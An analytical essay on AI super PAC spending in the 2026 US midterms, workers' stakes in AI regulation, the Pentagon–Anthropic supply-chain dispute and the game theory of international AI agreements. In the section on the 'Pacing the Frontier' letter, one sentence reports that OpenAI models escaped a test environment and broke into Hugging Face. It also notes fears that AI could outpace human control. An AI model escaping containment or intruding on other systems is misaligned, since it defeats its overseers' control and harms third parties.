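Bloomberg counted 41 winners for Leading the Future with two races still uncalled. In one of them, the Mississippi Senate race, the network backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. ABC News' *Democrat Colom flips Mississippi Senate seat* (2026) reported that AP called the race for her Democratic opponent, Scott Colom, on 11 November. The other race could still have added one winner.

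The spending figures are less reliable than the win counts. Public First supplied its own total, and its nonprofit does not have to disclose what it spends. Later filings may also raise the two AI networks' totals, as they did Elon Musk's. Just after the election, Bloomberg put his spending at more than $445 million, but December filings raised it to $486 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026).

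### Why win rates do not measure influence

A network can get a high win rate without changing a single result. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning, and eight who each have a 40 per cent chance. Even if its adverts have no effect at all, it should expect about 41 winners:

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.40 = 41.2

Leading the Future backed many likely winners. In the spring it supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners with Trump's endorsement, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). It also supported Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act. Sledge calculated that just 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

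Backing a safe candidate can be worthwhile for a donor who wants a grateful member of Congress more than an extra seat for either party. But the candidate's victory doesn't show whether the donor can win elections.

A group can have a lower win rate than another and still have more influence. If Public First's 17 candidates had each started with a 40 per cent chance, about seven would have won without help, so ten winners would be a good result. Its most plausible success may be Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Bloomberg reports that she narrowly won her primary after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million on her, so even a modest effect could have been enough.

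Groups can also spend money on a race because a candidate is in trouble. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a group close to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into the South Carolina Senate race in the final weeks, as Republican Darline Graham's seat came into danger. Bloomberg's figure was $4.1 million. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her weak position likely attracted the money, though a naive comparison of spending and results would suggest that the money hurt her.

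The national swing to the Democrats, who gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats, affected every spender's results. Musk backed Republicans, and only two of the 40 candidates he significantly supported won. Democrats also beat several Republicans whom Leading the Future had backed in competitive races, including Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against Flint and could claim his defeat as a success, but he might have lost anyway because of the swing.

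### What a credible estimate would need

To estimate the effect on elections, a researcher would need each candidate's chance of winning just before the network stepped in, taken from polls or forecasts made at the time. She would then compare the backed candidates with similar ones the network ignored, from the same party and in equally competitive districts. She would also have to account for opposing spending, which in the Bores race was $15 million against $8 million.

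Comparing backed candidates with similar unbacked ones doesn't work well in a single election, because there are too few of them. If the money did nothing, and 17 backed candidates and 17 perfectly matched unbacked ones all had an even chance of winning, luck would still produce a gap of three or more wins between the two groups about 39 per cent of the time. A network could get a better answer by randomly choosing which local media markets see its adverts and then comparing the votes, but it has little reason to publish the result.

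Donors spend on elections to get the laws they want, so the researcher would also have to see how the winners vote, which bills they sponsor and what amendments they demand. She would need to know the winners' views before they received the money, because networks choose candidates who already agree with them. It would be useful to compare districts where a backed candidate barely won a primary with districts where one barely lost.

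Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure because it doesn't appear in election results. If the attack on Bores persuaded 20 state legislators not to introduce AI bills, it was worth more to Leading the Future than one seat in Congress. A researcher could check whether legislators who planned to run for Congress sponsored fewer AI bills after June 2026. But legislators also saw encouraging examples in Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, who both won seats in Congress with help from Public First.

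### Did public attention weaken the industry?

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business has the most power over issues that attract little public attention. Politicians have no reason to master the details of these issues, so they tend to defer to companies that have. When voters start to care, a politician can lose more by siding with business than by opposing it. Culpepper drew mainly on conflicts over company takeovers in Europe and Japan.

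Fear of anti-AI voters does not seem to fully explain why the AI networks pulled back in the 2026 general election. The networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, and public anger about data centres, the large buildings that house AI chips, grew during the year. By 26 October, a week before the election, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, although its network had reported $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis. Observers quoted there thought the networks had misjudged public opinion. But Public First, the network that wanted stricter rules, also pulled back, and it had spent only $1.1 million. If fear of anti-AI voters were the whole explanation, Public First should have spent more as public concern grew.

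Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Three-quarters would oppose a new one in their community. People find it easy to tell a pollster that an issue mattered, so the 56 per cent total probably overstates how many votes the issue changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

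The local votes support Culpepper more clearly. Of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, 40 passed and one, in Harwood, North Dakota, failed, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other trackers' counts differed, but none showed the industry doing well. Some Republicans changed sides before the election. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", said it would stop issuing data-centre permits. He lost to a Democrat who said the pause existed in name only.

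These votes differ from a fight over frontier AI laws in two ways. Voters decided the measures directly, so the industry had no legislature or governor to lobby. And a data centre's harms fall on neighbours who can see it. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 28 per cent cited environmental concerns about data centres, 15 per cent quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI and the industry. Somebody who votes to protect the local water supply may have no opinion on whether AI developers should hire outside auditors.

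Culpepper's theory therefore suggests that AI companies may lose on data centres and on whether to have a federal AI law, because voters are watching, but still do well on the definitions, thresholds and deadlines inside the law. The Bores primary fits the theory badly, because it was the most prominent AI contest of the year and the industry's main critic lost. However, many voters there may have voted for other reasons.

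### Did money predict the outcome?

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in US federal policy and found that each side's resources only weakly predicted which side got its way. Rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side, which narrowed the gap in resources between sides, and existing policy had a strong advantage no matter who opposed it.

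The midterms are broadly consistent with this. Bores had more AI money behind him and lost. The clearest comparison comes from cryptocurrency, because the industry opposed the same Ohio Democrat, Sherrod Brown, in two consecutive elections. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) gives the figures:

| Year | Crypto money used against Brown | Brown's result |
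|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $40 million | Lost by 3.8 points |
| 2026 | More than $64 million | Won by 4.2 points |

The industry spent over 50% more and did much worse. Brown had a different opponent and a far better national political climate in 2026, and he had also softened his position on crypto. The industry's spending may have helped cause that softening, which would be a success that the election result doesn't show.

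But Baumgartner and colleagues studied who won policy disputes, and an election is only an early stage of one. Both AI networks also had tens of millions of dollars, so their contest isn't evidence of what would happen if only one side had money. Without Public First, candidates like Bores might have faced the industry alone, and Leading the Future's spending might have had much more effect.

### Blocking a bill and passing one

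Even a network that changes few election results can be effective if it only wants to block legislation. Most federal bills need a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature, so 41 senators can block one. A president can also block a bill with a veto if enough members of either chamber vote to sustain it. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

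Access to members may also be enough to win concessions. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat. He said afterwards that he had concerns about AI but that federal law should preserve American innovation and competitiveness. He may have believed this already, which could be why the network chose him.

Other beneficiaries have been less helpful to the network. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after winning. His statement is more ambiguous, since Leading the Future also wants a federal framework and they may differ only on how strict it should be. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of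 Congress to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending.

Blocking bills in Congress also helps Leading the Future only to a point. If Congress passes nothing, the patchwork of state laws that the network set out to replace stays in force in California, New York and Illinois. Overriding those laws takes the support of 60 senators, so Public First's allies can stop it with 41.

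## Workers as opponents and as supporters

Much of the money in the midterm campaigns came from a few executives, investors and companies. Workers have less to spend on politics, but they can vote, and some can strike or resign.

Workers will not all take the same side, because a measure that protects one person's job can eliminate another's. The table lists what would help and hurt each of four groups of workers, based on judgement rather than measurement.

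| Group | Measures likely to help | Measures likely to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whom AI may replace | Slowdowns; computing limits; rules that require a human to make certain decisions | Tests or certificates that give employers the confidence to automate |
| AI company employees who hold shares | Rules that burden rivals or prevent a ruinous accident | Slowdowns; licences; liability; a board's power to stop a release |
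| Workers who build data centres | Few, though disclosure and audits cost them little | Computing limits; slowdowns; local bans on data centres |
| Professionals with scarce expertise | Rules that require a licensed person to approve what AI produces | Certificates that let AI work without such approval |

Some workers in the first group may already be losing work. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research that found a 21 per cent fall in writing and coding job posts after ChatGPT appeared, and a 17 per cent fall in image-creation jobs after image generators appeared. A slowdown would give these workers more time to adapt, but an audit might give them less. If a company keeps its complaints staff because it doesn't trust a chatbot to handle complaints, a good audit report removes that reason to keep them.

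Employees with shares have more at stake than their salaries. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI testified in 2026 that his stake in the company was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). If a rule cut the company's value by a tenth, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million. That employee would also lose heavily if an accident ruined the company, so employees with shares have a financial reason to support some precautions.

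### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023, employees helped defeat a decision by OpenAI's board. A nonprofit controlled the company so that investors would not, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Disagreements about safety had already divided the company, but the board did not accuse him of creating a particular danger.

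Three days later, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for every director to resign and for Altman to return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce also offered to match their pay and shares, including for people whose US visas depended on their jobs. Altman was back by 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

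Altman's dismissal threatened a large payment to OpenAI's staff. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal valuing the company at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor report in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had planned to take part now expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. After he did, the sale went ahead at the original valuation, about three times the April valuation, and HRKatha reported that employees got an extra month to sell.

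Money was not the only motive that staff reported. Sohail, in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, summarises interviews by Business Insider:

- One employee did not think Altman was the best chief executive but pointed to the millions of dollars at stake.
- Some employees felt pressure to sign.
- A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, and a current one said that nobody wanted to work there.

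The letter accused the directors of lacking competence and judgement. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had helped to remove Altman but then signed the letter. He later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

These motives are hard to separate because they all led people to sign. A researcher could compare employees who held many shares with recent hires who held few, but when more than nine in ten people sign, the two groups' signing rates can't differ much. The signers also weren't all equally committed. Once 600 colleagues have signed, the next person risks little by joining them and may risk her standing in the office by refusing.

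The crisis is better evidence of the staff's power than of their motives. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run an AI company without staff. According to Fortune (2023), the attempt failed because of the threat of mass departure, which Microsoft's job guarantee made believable. Even if the threat was a bluff, the directors would have risked the company by testing it. Staff could defeat a rule that lets a board stop a profitable release in the same way if most of them own shares and have offers from rivals. The rule would be stronger if the staff had agreed in advance on the conditions for stopping.

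### A letter from people who could lose from a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Signatories included Sutskever, by then at another company, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had resigned in support of Altman during the 2023 crisis and later returned.

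The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One worry was that AI systems might design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

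An invented example shows why an employee might want a joint slowdown but resist one at her own company. She holds $10 million in shares:

- If her company slows down alone, customers move to rivals and her shares lose 40 per cent, or $4 million.
- If every company slows down, her shares lose 10 per cent, or $1 million.

If the reduction in risk is worth $2 million to her in either case, she supports the joint slowdown but opposes the lone one. Experts Nolan interviewed saw the same free-riding problem among companies, which could fall behind less cautious rivals if they slowed down alone.

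The letter is weak evidence that the signatories would accept even the $1 million loss. It commits them to nothing, and signing it did not mean defying an employer. OpenAI itself published a statement accepting that the world might one day need to pace AI development (reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Altman had said much the same on a podcast, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

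The 1,324 signatories were also a minority of the staff. OpenAI alone has about 4,500 employees, so they would be less than a third of its workforce even if they all worked there. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, distrusted the government or never seen the letter. Still, the signatories know the technology well and many probably own shares, so their concern is harder to dismiss as a rival's attempt to hold the industry back.

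In another staff letter in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so the signatories were asking their employers to risk losing business. OpenAI staff also objected to their president's political donations. Neither protest would have cost an employee nearly as much as a long slowdown. A better test of the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories would be whether they stay and keep supporting the policy after a binding slowdown has cut the value of their shares.

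### What the Swing riots can tell us

Workers who expect a technology to replace them have sometimes tried to stop it by force. In 1830, farm labourers in England began the Captain Swing riots, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. One of their targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

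In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines helped to cause the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and matched the locations to records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one. After they allowed for population, the share of farm workers and other differences, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots.

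That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Soil type affects where machines spread, but riots can't change the soil. They compared parishes with no heavy soil and parishes with nothing else:

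- Recorded machines per parish: 0.034 fewer on heavy soil
- Riots per parish: 0.218 fewer on heavy soil
- Riots per machine: 0.218 ÷ 0.034 = 6.4

The method is valid only if soil affected riots through the machines alone. In support of this assumption, Caprettini and Voth found that soil type did not predict unrest before 1830 and was unrelated to spending on poor relief or to the share of people working in agriculture.

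The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine looks too high, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one, so the records omit many machines. If the records included only one machine in nine everywhere, the real difference between the soils would be about 0.31 machines, and the effect would fall to about 0.7 riots per machine. The study therefore gives good evidence that the machines caused unrest, but much weaker evidence of how much.

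Caprettini and Voth's study also suggests when displaced workers fight. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the rest, probably because labourers there could find other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, which many labourers had used to keep animals. They treat both results as tentative, because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

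For AI, the study points to places where many people lose a large part of their income at once and have few other jobs nearby. Caprettini and Voth note that more recent technologies usually displaced workers gradually and created skilled jobs, while threshing machines did neither. An analyst could check which pattern AI follows in a given town or occupation. A group of 5,000 call-centre workers in a city with few other employers would deserve more attention than the same number spread across a country.

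The riots are less useful for predicting views on a particular safety law. The labourers wanted to stop a machine, so the closest modern equivalent is support for a slowdown, not opposition to a safety measure. They would have gained nothing from a rule that made threshing machines less likely to injure their operators, and a test for whether an AI model can help build biological weapons would do nothing for a translator who is losing clients. Most farm labourers in 1830 also had no vote, so their violence is a poor guide to what people do when they can elect a different government.

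It is also unclear whether the riots slowed the technology. The army suppressed them, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. In an earlier version of the study, Caprettini and Voth (2017) claimed that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published article omits this claim.

### Losing status without losing income

The labourers lost income, but people can also resent a loss of status alone. Suppose a bookkeeper's pay stays the same after her firm adopts AI. She used to decide how to treat difficult accounts, and now she checks the software's entries. Her younger colleagues no longer ask for her advice. An analyst who looked only at her pay would not expect her to object.

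*The Politics of Social Status* (Gidron and Hall, 2017) uses surveys from 20 developed democracies in which people placed themselves on a scale from the bottom to the top of society. Those who placed themselves lower were more likely to support parties of the populist right. The relative status of men without a college education had fallen in many of these countries since 1987. Gidron and Hall argue that economic and cultural changes combined to cause this, so status is not an alternative to economic explanations.

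Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) is more directly about technology. Kurer used surveys that followed the same people over time in three democracies to study clerks, machine operators and others whose routine work is relatively easy to automate. He found that a sense of relative decline, rather than poverty, drove support for conservative and especially right-wing populist parties. Many of these workers still had their jobs, so an analyst who counts only layoffs would miss some of the political effect of automation.

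Neither study measured support for AI rules. The link between status and voting could also run both ways, because a party that tells its supporters society looks down on them may persuade some to rate their own status lower. Kurer's evidence predates the spread of chatbots, which can do work that used to give lawyers, doctors and programmers their standing. Those professionals have more money and better organisations than most routine workers, so they may turn to lobbying sooner than to a new party.

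Hazra and colleagues describe research in which nurses worried about the future value of skills they had spent their lives building. Requiring a nurse or doctor to approve an AI system's advice would protect that value as well as patients. Certifying the system to treat patients on its own would threaten the value of their skills, even if the hospital guaranteed everyone's salary. Paying displaced workers may therefore not end their opposition.

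Professionals may also be right about the danger. A doctor who insists on human approval may have seen the software make serious mistakes. One way to separate the motives is to ask whether she would still insist on approval if good trials showed that the system made fewer mistakes without it. If so, she is probably defending something besides patient safety, which could be her income or her status.

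### Where unions and safety groups agree

Unions and AI safety groups have found it easiest to cooperate against federal preemption of state AI laws. In 2025 many safety groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The unions and safety groups did not need to agree on how states should regulate AI, because both expected to get more from the states than from Congress.

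The House draft of June 2026 was a harder test because it offered safety groups something in return for a three-year freeze on new state laws about how companies build AI systems. It would have required independent audits of the largest developers twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

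The draft let states keep their labour laws and continue to regulate how employers use AI, so unions would not have lost their existing protections. They may have worried that it would set a precedent, or thought that Congress was giving workers too little. A safety group that cares most about catastrophic risks could reasonably accept three years of preemption in return for federal audits, but a union whose members worry about layoffs gets little from audits and has less reason to give anything up for them.

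California treated the two sets of demands differently in 2025. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill sponsored by the California Labor Federation that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 7 would have affected employers throughout the economy, while SB 53 put duties on a few AI developers, so the unions probably faced more opponents.

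Hazra and colleagues want safety researchers to treat the future of work as part of AI safety. Their recommendations include support for displaced workers and payments to people whose writing or art companies use to train AI. Adding these measures to a bill might win support from more unions but could lose support from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported the Illinois audits, might oppose the same audits in a bill that also made them pay for training data. Adding the measures makes sense only if the unions would bring more votes than the companies would take away.

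The sharpest division is likely to be over data centres. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions, has supported data-centre building as a source of work. Suppose that a site would employ 1,500 builders for two years and 100 technicians for the next 20:

- Construction: 1,500 × 2 = 3,000 years of work
- Operation: 100 × 20 = 2,000 years of work

Cancelling the site would eliminate more construction work than operating work, and the builders would lose theirs within two years. The builders also have an organisation ready to speak for them, while many of the future technicians don't yet know they would work there. A union for call-centre staff might want the same site cancelled because its computers could replace the union's members.

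This makes the local campaigns against data centres an awkward model for a national alliance. Each restriction that voters passed in November could take work from union builders. A federation that represents both builders and call-centre staff may say little about computing limits and instead support laws on how employers use AI, which divide its members less. A company that wants to build a data centre can deepen the division by promising, before the local council votes, to hire union labour.

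## Governments that would lose power

A government can lobby against a safety measure that would reduce its power, but it can also cancel a supplier's contracts or use national-security law against the supplier. It can also refuse to sign a treaty, and no court can make it sign.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company's own rules can take a decision away from a government. Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means attacks a machine carries out without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern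 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have stopped little that the Pentagon planned to do, and the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI. The war secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control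 belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company, according to MeriTalk.

The limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The Pentagon had also accepted similar limits in July 2025, when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. But contractual limits can still cause problems. An officer in charge of a missile-defence system that has to fire within seconds might not know whether the contract allowed it. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

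On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

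The Pentagon could have bought a different model, so its wider punishment of Anthropic is easier to explain if it wanted to deter other suppliers from setting limits, or if it feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with the company immediately afterwards, which doesn't fit a fear of sabotage.

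The Pentagon applied the supply chain risk label under two different laws, so two courts reviewed it and reached opposite results, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Anthropic won almost all its claims on 27 August | The Pentagon won by two votes to one on 25 September |
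| Main reason | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory change it through updates |
| Effect | Blocks the wider bans, but lets the Pentagon choose another supplier | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts |

The appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had seen no evidence of malice by Anthropic and had called the decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

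Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). That forecast would be more convincing with a count of similar requests the court had denied.

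Neither side had given way by late November. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two limits in the court record.

Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has checked that estimate. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. The company withstood the exclusion and raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on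 19 November. A smaller developer that earned most of its revenue from defence might have accepted the Pentagon's terms within the three days. Analysts judging whether a developer's limits on government use will last should therefore check how much of its revenue comes from that government.

### Why states refuse agreements that would make both safer

Anthropic could take its dispute to court, but no court can enforce a bargain between states that distrust each other. The commitment problem is therefore worse for those states than for a company and a legislature.

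James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight. War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to war. One of Fearon's answers is that a state that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later, so its rival may fight now to avoid bargaining from a weaker position. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops this argument and shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts far enough and fast enough.

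For example, two states will divide territory worth 100 next year, and a war would cost each of them 10.

- If state A fights today, it has a 70 per cent chance of taking everything, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60.
- By next year A's chance will have fallen to 30 per cent. State B could then expect 60 from a war, so it will leave A no more than 40.

B can promise A 60 points, but nothing will force B to keep the promise once B is stronger, so A fights today. The bargain fails because power shifts by 40 points while the war destroys only 20. B could prevent the war by giving A something worth 20 points today, if B had anything suitable to give.

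A government that expects to lose power under an agreement may choose an AI race instead, much as it might choose a war. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if an agreement limited the computing power anyone may use to train a model, AI would still improve, because developers would find better algorithms and training data. A country that was behind could therefore catch up while the limit held the leader back, and then demand a higher limit or weaker inspections. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the leader could lose its advantage soon after a treaty began.

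States that trust each other's promises can still fail to agree on terms. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner studied how states negotiated over broadcasting, radio frequencies and telecommunications. They often agreed that cooperation would help everyone, but each way of cooperating favoured different states, and the more powerful states usually got the version they preferred. The invented figures below show this problem for two countries that want a common test for dangerous AI models.

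| Outcome | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| No common test | 0 | 0 |
| American test | 5 | 2 |
| Chinese test | 2 | 5 |

Both countries are better off with either test than with no common test, so neither gains by abandoning the one they choose. But each may hold out for its own version, and inspectors can't settle that dispute because nobody is cheating.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack, and that often no level of monitoring does both. They found evidence for this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. In AI, inspectors who only measured a data centre's electricity use might miss a banned training run. Inspectors who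 read the code would probably catch it, but they could also copy the algorithms that keep the country ahead or learn what its military uses AI for.

Better technology could make this trade-off less severe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes proposed AI chips with an extra processor that could prove facts about what the chip had computed. A country could show that it had kept to a limit without handing over its model. Inspectors would also test a random sample of chips for tampering. If 1,000 chips had been tampered with, testing one chip in a thousand would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

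But each country would have to trust a chip that the other might have designed with a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it jointly, or fitting it with two processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip works. Some versions of the scheme would also make chips stop working unless a group of states regularly approved a software update. Any state whose approval was essential could then threaten to shut down the others' AI industries. A country might refuse the chips for that reason even if they solved the problem of spying.

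*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more hopeful about cooperation. People who want their country to win a race to superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, usually assume that the first such system would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and losing control of such a powerful system would be disastrous. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody races, and should race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think inspections could solve it.

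Katzke and Futerman's conclusion holds only if both governments accept how dangerous the race is and inspectors can tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. They expect telling the two apart to be easy, which seems doubtful because a company can use the same data centre to train a model one month and serve customers the next.

### A rule for when a state would join

Aarne and Petrie use a simple mathematical model to study when states would keep to an AI agreement, and they suggest that the decision to join one works in a similar way. The version below is a simplification of their model. A state joins if:

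value of the agreement > (1 − *d*) × *p* × *W*

Here *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, *p* is the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and *W* is the value of winning. The right-hand side is the expected value of racing for the state. The agreement is worth 1 to each state, and losing the race and a catastrophe are each worth 0.

The table uses *W* = 1.5, so winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the follower has 20 per cent.

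| Chance of catastrophe (*d*) | Leader's value of racing | Follower's value of racing | Does the leader join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.27 | Only with concessions |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.21 | Yes |

The leader changes its mind when *d* is about 0.17. If *d* is above one-third, even a state that was certain to win would join. (Aarne and Petrie's text gives a different formula for this threshold, 1/*W*, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/*W*.)

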